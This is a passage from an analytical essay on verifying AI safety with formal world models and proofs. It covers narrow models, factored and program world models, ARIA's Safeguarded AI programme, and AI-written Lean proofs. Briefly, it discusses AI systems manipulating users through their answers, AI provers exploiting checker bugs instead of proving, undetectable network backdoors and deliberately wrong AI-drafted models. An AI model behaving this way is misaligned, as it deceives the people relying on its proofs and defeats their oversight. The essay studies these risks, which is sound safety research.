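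Ammann's best example of a narrow model is about viruses. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, had argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would mean simulating an entire body. Ammann replies that a guarantee can address the much simpler question of whether any protein in the virus can get it into a human cell. A verifier would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. Thirty viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins would give 90,000 pairs to check. The test would reject some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells to work.

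Checking pairs is sound only if the proteins act independently. Herpes simplex virus uses four surface proteins together to enter a cell, so a test of whether each protein can cause entry alone might pass all four. Testing whether any protein binds to human cells would be safer, but Ammann acknowledges that this is too broad and would also flag many useful sequences. Narrowing the question greatly reduces the number of variables, but it still requires knowing how the remaining ones interact.

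### Allowing for whatever people might do

Some narrow tasks still involve people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would itself be a form of general AI. They suggest instead listing a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

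This works well when physics limits what a person can do. Suppose a delivery robot must not touch a pedestrian who can move at up to two metres per second. To guarantee safety for one second, the robot only has to stay out of a circle with a radius of two metres around the pedestrian's starting position, so the model needs that position but nothing about the pedestrian's intentions. Over ten seconds the radius grows to 20 metres, and the robot may have nowhere to go. Ammann therefore favours guarantees over short periods, with a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two.

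Conversation has no comparable speed limit. If a model of someone reading chemistry advice allows every action the reader might take, some will be harmful and the guarantee will be useless. If it excludes the harmful actions, someone has to justify the exclusion, which requires knowing a lot about people.

Ammann proposes a different safeguard for AIs that might manipulate their users. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining. This could work for factoring a number, but an email or a business plan has no unique correct version. Ammann suggests relaxing the rule by capping the information in the AI's choice of answer. But a page of English carries roughly 3,000 bits, so a cap that allowed ordinary writing would leave plenty of room for manipulation.

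### What a narrow model leaves out

Some replies to Ammann's post object to the choice of domains. One commenter complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the risks of near-future AI to argue that it is important. Another asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover without one.

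The sceptics' point is strongest for general agents, which act through people, software and institutions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) illustrates some of what a model of an agent's surroundings has to include. It describes a language model trained to predict how seven kinds of environment will respond to an agent, including web search, command lines, Android phones and software projects. In web search, the only record of the current state is the conversation so far. A conversation of just 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The model also does not cover what happens outside the computer, such as what a customer will do after reading the agent's email or how a company will react to a report.

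Predictions inside the computer can also be wrong in ways that matter for safety. *GlobeBench* (Liu et al., 2026) reports cases where such a simulator invented a rule and blocked an action that the real environment would have accepted. This makes the model unsound, even though it may look cautious. If a model predicts that a computer will refuse a command to delete a folder, a verifier may approve a policy that issues the command, and the real computer will then delete the folder.

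Delgrange similarly calls methods that build policies from explicit finite models impractical for open-ended domains. These objections don't apply to a verified controller for a power grid, and Ammann and the sceptics also largely agree about chatbots. They disagree about the many systems in between, such as an agent that runs part of a company's software. Such an agent's world might have hundreds of variables, so whether a proof is feasible depends on how those variables interact.

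### Objects that rarely interact

There is a good argument that most of the world has helpful structure. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that in an everyday scene most objects are stationary, and interactions usually involve only a few objects. Researchers try to exploit this with object-centric world models, which store a separate set of numbers for each object.

*Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, 2026) tested the idea on a simulated table where a robot pushes between three and eight boxes. For each box, one small network predicts whether it will move and another predicts how far. The model leaves a box unchanged if it predicts that the box won't move. Its average error was 2.5 to 4.6 times lower than that of a network that predicts the whole scene at once. It also detected movement nearly as well in scenes with a different number of boxes than it was trained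 on.

Almost all of the improvement came from predicting that stationary boxes would stay still. In scenes with eight boxes, the average error for boxes that moved was 0.466, compared with 0.470 for assuming that nothing moves. A planner using the model pushed a box to its goal in 23% of attempts, compared with 15% for random actions and 100% for the same planner with the true simulator. The network that detects movement missed between 19% and 29% of the moving boxes, depending on a training setting. A verifier that relied on this network would be unsound, because the model would rule out collisions that can happen.

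Even a perfect model of this table would be harder to verify than it looks. Ignoring speeds, each of the eight boxes has two position coordinates and an angle, and the pusher has two coordinates, which makes 26 variables. If a box's next position depended only on itself, the pusher and one particular neighbour, a grid with eight cells per axis would need bounds for about 17 million combinations. But the box might touch any of the other seven. A factored model with one fixed list of influences for each variable has to cover every interaction that might happen, even if few happen at any one moment. Each list would therefore include all 26 variables, and the grid would need bounds for 8²⁶, or about 3 × 10²³, combinations.

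A model can avoid this by storing a separate table for each possible neighbour. That adds little with eight boxes, and even 100 objects form only 4,950 pairs. *World Models* (2026), a survey, says that object-centric models scale poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. For verification, quadratic growth would be far better than exponential growth. But pushes can travel along a row of boxes, and each extra box in the row multiplies the size of the row's table by 512.

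The survey's other, more serious concern is that these models assume the world divides cleanly into objects. That is reasonable for boxes but much less so for smoke, a crowd or a legal contract. *Graph World Models* (2026) notes that object-centric methods mainly model small numbers of separate entities.

### Structure that training hides

A learned model may also lose structure that the world has. Suppose two boxes sit at x and y on a line, and an encoder stores their sum and difference instead. This loses no information, but if only the first box shakes, both stored numbers change by the same amount. Noise that was independent in the original variables is therefore completely dependent in the new ones, so a factored model of the latent space would be unsound. Researchers call such a representation entangled.

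Training tends to produce entangled representations unless something prevents it. *HCLSM* (2026) reports that training pushes the model to collapse separate objects into one distributed code, and counters this by training in two stages. In tests on real robot data, objects began to separate in space, but numerical instability appeared at 262 million parameters and above. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects during training so that the network has to learn how objects affect each other. These techniques make useful structure more likely, but a proof would still need a bound on any influence that remains between the supposedly separate parts.

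### World models written as programs

Structure is much easier to find in a world model written as a program, because a verifier can identify which variables each line uses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, and expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges. Several teams have since tried this approach in games.

An early system, WorldCoder, writes one Python program for the entire environment. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead combines hundreds of small programs, each describing one rule, such as "touching a skull kills the player". From less than a minute of play, PoE-World wrote more than 4,000 lines describing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, while WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 and its model wrongly allowed the player to fly.

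Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model the written rules of ten games and a few recorded matches. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, gave their system no rules, so it had to learn a version of the survival game Crafter from a single life. The game's state has around 150 entries, including the positions of zombies and the player's inventory.

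| Environment | System | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five games with no hidden information | Lehrach and colleagues | Correct transitions | Nearly 100% |
| Four games with hidden information | Lehrach and colleagues | Correct transitions | 98–100% |
| Gin rummy | Lehrach and colleagues | Correct transitions | About 75% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | WorldCoder | Entire next observation correct | 10% |
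| Montezuma's Revenge | PoE-World | Entire next observation correct | 31% |
| Crafter | Khan and colleagues | True next state ranked first among 7 to 11 options | 19% (chance: 8.5%) |

Programs are very accurate when someone supplies clear rules, and much less accurate when a system has to work out the rules of a messy environment. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Lehrach and colleagues' version of chess uses 250 numbers to describe what a player sees, more than the number of entries in Crafter.

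The scores in the lower rows may understate how useful such models could be for verification. A sound proof depends on the whole set of next states the model allows, not just the most likely one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say their model tends to allow too many futures, which is the safer kind of error. A better test for verification would report how often the true next state falls outside the allowed set and how large the set is.

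Newer agents write much better programs. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays puzzle games whose rules it has to discover. It writes a Python model of each game and checks the model against everything it has seen. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested a later version with GPT-5.6 Sol that completed all 25. However, at the highest effort setting, an agent that only had to keep a written description of each game also completed all 25. Capable agents may therefore not need a program that a verifier could check, and developers may have to pay extra to get one.

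The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that programs also have to be written for each environment. This approach fits Ammann's plan to build many narrow applications. It helps less with an agent that moves between environments, because the connections between them also need to be modelled.

### Rules that ordinary tests miss

Rodionov warns that a program can reproduce every past observation and still be wrong about situations the agent has not met. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured how much this can matter by adding a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program without the rule could score 100% on a sample of random games and was more than 98% accurate on the positions its own planner examined. But it won only 40% of its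 games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with about 50% in a fair match.

As with rare failures in rollouts, a small sample can miss a rare rule. A sample of 20 random games misses this one 60% of the time, and it takes 182 games to reduce the risk to 1%. In his tests, the language models encoded rules they were given but did not work out the missing one, even from examples that showed it in action.

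Better sampling helped more than extra data. In another game, a program inferred hidden information incorrectly, and 2,000 random games did not reveal the error. Replacing one of them with a game played by a skilled planner exposed it. For AI safety, this means that a model's list of interactions may look complete in ordinary use but lack the one that a capable agent would seek out.

### When one event disables every safeguard

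Missing a shared cause can be even more misleading. Suppose an AI system has ten safeguards and each fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

Now suppose that a power cut, which has probability 0.001, disables all of them. For each safeguard to keep its overall failure rate of 0.01, it must fail with probability q when the power is on, where

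0.001 + 0.999q = 0.01

so q is about 0.009. The probability that all ten fail is then

0.001 + 0.999 × q¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

A factored model that assumes independence is wrong by a factor of 10¹⁷, even though its figure for each safeguard is exactly right. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this error. Even if the shared event happened only once in a billion times, the true probability would still be 100 billion times higher than the model's estimate.

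If we know nothing about how the failures are related, we can guarantee only that all ten safeguards fail together with probability at most 0.01. The other nine then add nothing to the proof, even if they are useful in practice.

The remedy is to make the power supply a variable in the model. Once we know whether the power is on, the safeguards are independent again, and a factored model with this one extra variable gives the right answer. But this only works for causes that someone has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues mention using several different models to detect malicious inputs, and correctly say that the failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent. If the detectors were trained on similar data, one unusual input might get past them all, and it is hard to see what variable would represent that shared weakness.

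Program-based world models have the same weakness. Both Piriyakulkij and colleagues and Khan and colleagues assume that the features of the next state are independent of one another, given what has happened so far. In Montezuma's Revenge, this assumption allowed impossible scenes, so the PoE-World team added rules that apply to several features at once. The planner succeeded in five of nine attempts with these rules and two of nine without them. Accuracy at predicting the next observation barely changed, at 31% and 30%, so the usual measure barely detected that the missing dependence mattered.

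### Agents that create new connections

The AI's actions can make even an accurate map of the interactions out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous cars after getting used to them. A model built from earlier traffic would not link the cars' cautious policy to other drivers' behaviour.

Software can create such links quickly. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set the price of a biology textbook based on each other's listings. One charged about 0.998 times its rival's price and the other about 1.27 times. Each rule was harmless by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% in every round, until one copy cost more than $23 million. This loop would fail the small-gain test for verifying components separately, but nobody would have run the test because neither seller knew the loop existed.

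An AI agent that can write programs could connect almost any two systems it has access to. With 100 variables, there are 9,900 possible directed links between them, and a sound model would have to allow for every link the agent might create. Developers could restrict the agent's permissions so that it can create only a few kinds of link that the model already includes. That would make verification much easier, but it would also prevent some of the work that makes a general agent useful.

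### Evidence that would settle it

Much of this disagreement persists because few people have measured the structure of the environments where AI agents work. Researchers could do so in a sandboxed copy of a real deployment by changing one variable at a time, recording which others change, and building a graph of direct influences. They could also estimate the environment's effective dimension, meaning the smallest number of variables needed to predict the chance of failure to within a chosen error.

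The size of a sparse factored model depends heavily on how many direct influences each variable has. For 100 variables with eight cells per axis and one action, the model needs about 420 MB if each variable has five direct influences, but 14 TB if each has ten. Researchers would also have to measure how far a small disturbance spreads over time, because a compact model can still have a value function that depends on every variable. They would need to test states that a capable agent would seek out, and combinations of changes, since some links appear only when two changes occur together.

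A sound and useful bound for one strongly coupled domain would be even better evidence. The large networks that researchers have verified so far mostly had weak links between their parts. A regional power grid, one of the domains Ammann considers suitable, would be a harder test. Its generators share a single frequency, so losing one affects all the others within seconds, and a storm can bring down several lines at once. Researchers could include storms in the model and try to prove that an AI controller keeps the frequency within its limits for an hour with a probability of, say, 99.9%. Such a proof would show that these methods can sometimes handle strong coupling and shared causes of failure. If serious attempts kept producing bounds near zero, or succeeded only by leaving out the storms, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

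## Disagreement over what more capable AI provers would change

A verifier benefits from helpful structure in a world model only when someone finds a proof that uses it. This has traditionally taken experts years. The developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, spent about 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of C code with a 200,000-line proof. AI systems now write much longer proofs in days. Optimists think this will make it feasible to verify rich world models, while sceptics think finding proofs is not the main obstacle.

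### The optimistic case

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing scores 1, and tools that automatically search for inputs that break the system score 4 or 5. A verifier at level 8 can calculate how much of the state space it has yet to cover. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which a grid abstraction provides, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees require at least level 8. They accept that reaching that level takes a great deal of specialised work even for simple properties of software, but they think AI could do much of it.

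To train such an AI, they would start with existing papers in mathematics and computer science. A language model would translate the papers' statements into a formal language, and a second model would try to prove them. A proof checker would accept or reject each attempt, and both models would learn from the successes. They think the prover would pose little danger because it would interact only with the checker and know little about the outside world.

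Dalrymple and colleagues say that a proof is hard to find but easy to check. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people would need to understand and trust only that code, not the proof itself.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* extends this hope to the world model itself. Ammann concedes that people have historically written formal models far too slowly, but thinks "AI progress seems poised to solve large parts of this problem for us". An AI assistant could draft parts of a model, suggest changes and look for surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. She would not let it write the whole model unsupervised, because it might introduce errors, perhaps deliberately.

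Dickson, the critic she is answering, agrees that AI will help with proving. He objects that modelling and specification are harder, and that an AI able to do those well may arrive too late to make anything safe.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI act only after a verifier had proved a quantitative safety guarantee, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK were to work on such guarantees.

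In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went instead to open-source tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

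ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

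ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, not any failure to prove things about physical systems. The tools should still be able to describe continuous, random and neural components. But most of the new demonstrations will concern software, where the state is discrete and noise usually matters little. Even if these demonstrations succeed completely, they may not show whether anyone can bound the failure probability of a noisy system with 50 variables.

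### What AI proved in 2026

There is now strong evidence that AI can find and write enormous proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, the company's AI, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Claude worked largely by itself and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the work was mainly translation.

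The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test, because nobody had a proof to translate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one that he had found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They had confirmed four things:

- the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis;
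- the code compiles;
- the code proves that exact statement;
- several independent checkers accept the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks of all 175,187 files, which also confirmed a more general version of the result. A proof of only 76,000 lines followed five days after the first release and also passed his checks.

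People were confident in the proof well before they understood it. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which the guide proves outright. Dalrymple and colleagues were therefore right that people can rely on a proof they don't yet understand.

The checkers needed some work first. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding software bugs during 2026, including bugs in Lean's checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being told to. Breitner responded with a checker that has been proved never to accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it, along with another verified checker, to check Alpöge's proof.

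There is less evidence for large software. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that an earlier American project put formally verified components, including seL4, into a helicopter that then withstood sustained attacks by security experts. But the work such proofs require has tended to grow steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is funding its eight projects to find out how far AI can change that.

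### Finding, writing and checking a proof

A proof can be hard to find, long to write down or slow to check, and AI does not help equally with all three. A few examples show how different the costs can be:

| Proof | Finding it | Length | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | Unsolved for 167 years | 17 million lines | About a day |
| Grid bound for 20 variables, 8 cells per axis | A standard recipe | 10¹⁸ values | Infeasible |
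| Barrier function for the 100-variable ring | One good idea | About a page | Minutes |

Finding the proof for a grid abstraction is the easy part, because robust value iteration is a fixed procedure that leaves even a brilliant prover nothing to discover. The difficulty is the proof's length, since it has to include a value for every cell. With eight cells per axis and one line per cell, a proof for eight variables would already be about as long as Alpöge's first version.

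Shortening such a proof by a constant factor achieves little. Cutting 17 million lines to 76,000 is a more than 200-fold reduction, but on this grid the same reduction allows only two or three more variables.

AI can help far more by replacing the grid with a different kind of proof. IMPaCT's 14-variable benchmark and the 100-variable ring both have short proofs of this kind, but both problems are easy enough for a person to solve. The best reason for optimism is that a capable prover might find equally short proofs for systems where nobody would think to look for them.

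A short proof can take a long time to check. "This program outputs 0.97 when run on a 20-variable grid" fits on one line, but the obvious way to check it is to run the program. Neural certificates raise a similar problem. Ammann thinks a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and favours certificates that are far easier for verifiers to check than for AI to find. Some certificates meet that description, but for noisy systems, researchers have mostly checked neural certificates cell by cell, so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Better training would not solve this unless it also produced networks that a verifier could check in some other way.

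### When short proofs exist

The pigeonhole principle shows how much the form of a proof can matter. If 101 pigeons share 100 holes, at least one hole must contain two pigeons. Many automated reasoning programs rely on a rule called resolution, which combines two statements to eliminate a variable. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the length of even the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. But Stephen Cook had already found proofs whose length grows only polynomially, by allowing the prover to define new variables.

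A grid's exponential length may come from the method rather than from the claim being proved, as with resolution. Pessimists who have shown only that grids are too long therefore haven't ruled out a shorter proof by another method.

Some claims probably have no short proof in any form. A single failed run, which anyone can replay, proves that a system without noise is unsafe, but proving it safe requires ruling out failure in every possible run. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers always have short evidence that is quick to check, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. In 1979, Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that short proofs exist for every true claim of a basic "this never happens" type only if the two classes are the same. Most researchers believe they are different. If so, some safe systems have no short proof of safety for any AI to find.

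The outlook is worse still for factored decision processes, where the general planning problem is PSPACE-complete even over a moderate number of steps. If every correct answer had a short certificate, NP would contain all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

Interactive proofs partly avoid this difficulty, because nobody has to write out or read an exponentially long proof. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast checker can verify any answer to a problem of this kind by asking a powerful prover a series of random questions, with only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer. But the prover still has to work out the answers, which can take exponential time. A prover that relied on the 20-variable grid would have to compute all 10¹⁸ values.

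Like the earlier hardness results, these results concern the worst case. Checking whether a logical formula has a solution is NP-complete, yet chip designers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. Complexity theory doesn't show whether a particular warehouse or power grid is a hard case, so the only way to find out is to try.

Cryptography gives a reason to expect verification to be hard in some typical cases as well as the worst ones. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a developer could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect in a network. Suppose that no efficient method can distinguish a developer's backdoored networks from its clean ones. A sound prover would never certify a backdoored network as free of backdoors, so if it could efficiently certify most of the clean ones, it would distinguish the two groups, contradicting the assumption. Even a superhuman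 AI would face this limit if it had only the weights. The developer might avoid it by producing evidence during training that the network is clean.

### A theorem and a trained network

The Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many numbers, and a finite proof would cover them all. The number of cases a claim covers is therefore not in itself an obstacle to proving it. The cases need to have something in common that a proof can use, and the numbers in the Riemann hypothesis all come from one function with a short definition.

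A trained network may have no such definition. The cart-pole model that Mathiesen and colleagues tried to verify is tiny by modern standards, but it has about 68,000 weights. Just stating a claim about it takes almost as many numbers as the shorter Riemann proof has lines. For a network with a billion weights at two bytes each, the statement would take up two gigabytes.

A long statement can have a short proof if most of its details don't matter, but often they do. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input violates even a simple property of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. A single such input proves that the property fails, but there may be no short proof that it holds.

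Training creates some patterns that a proof can use. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues worked out how small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had learned to pick the largest of several numbers, and used this to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. The better they understood the mechanism, the shorter they could make a proof without weakening its bound too much.

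Their main difficulty was the part of the weights that seemed to follow no pattern. A short proof cannot describe each of these irregularities, so it has to assume the worst case. Suppose 1,000 irregularities each shift a result by 0.01, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3. A proof that uses only the size of each shift must allow for a total of 10. In a network with many layers, that allowance can grow until the bound is useless. A more capable prover would find any patterns that people had missed, but it could not briefly describe weights that have no pattern.

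Developers can replace a network that is hard to verify, whereas mathematicians trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis cannot switch to a more convenient conjecture. Kong and colleagues build verification into training for this reason. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest replacing some networks with ordinary code that AI writes and proves correct. Such replacements work well for controllers, since many different controllers may be good enough. They are less helpful for world models, because a model that is easy to verify must also match a world that nobody designed to make verification easy.

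The accuracy of the model also limits how far the success in mathematics carries over. Three of the Lean and Mathlib communities' four checks would work as well for a safety bound, because they concern only the code and the proof. The fourth, confirming that the statement is the right one, would be much harder. Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, and experts had carefully vetted it. For a safety bound, the statement includes the entire world model and the safety specification, and even a perfect proof checker would not detect that the model left out forklifts. Ammann's revised plan accounts for this problem by funding tools to help people examine specifications and assumptions.

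### A test that could settle it

The most convincing evidence would be a safety bound that an AI found and a trusted program checked, for a learned, noisy model with dozens of strongly coupled variables. For example, researchers could train a network on records from a chemical plant to predict the probabilities of the next values of 40 temperatures, pressures and flows. An independent group should choose the plant before anyone attempts a proof, and check that its parts interact too strongly for the usual methods of verifying components separately.

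The AI would then have to prove that a given controller keeps the modelled plant within its limits for a day with probability at least 99.9%, from any normal starting state. Researchers should first simulate about 6,900 days from a wide range of starting states. If no run failed, the researchers could be 99.9% confident that the average failure rate was below one in a thousand. If the AI then failed to find a proof, the difficulty of proving safety would be a more likely explanation than a dangerous controller.

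A single success would refute the claim that such proofs are always out of reach, but it might depend on a favorable feature of one plant. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with models of 10, 20 and 40 variables and record each proof's length and checking time. If doubling the number of variables made the proofs four times as long, models with hundreds of variables would look feasible. If each added variable doubled the length, going from 20 variables to 40 would make the proof about a million times longer.

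One failed attempt would be weak evidence, since the Riemann hypothesis stood for 167 years before it was proved. The sceptics' position would be much stronger if AI provers kept solving famous problems in mathematics but repeatedly failed to verify systems that appeared safe in simulation. The best evidence for their view would be a theorem like Haken's, quite possibly first proved by an AI, showing that for realistic learned models every certificate of some very broad kind must be exponentially long.
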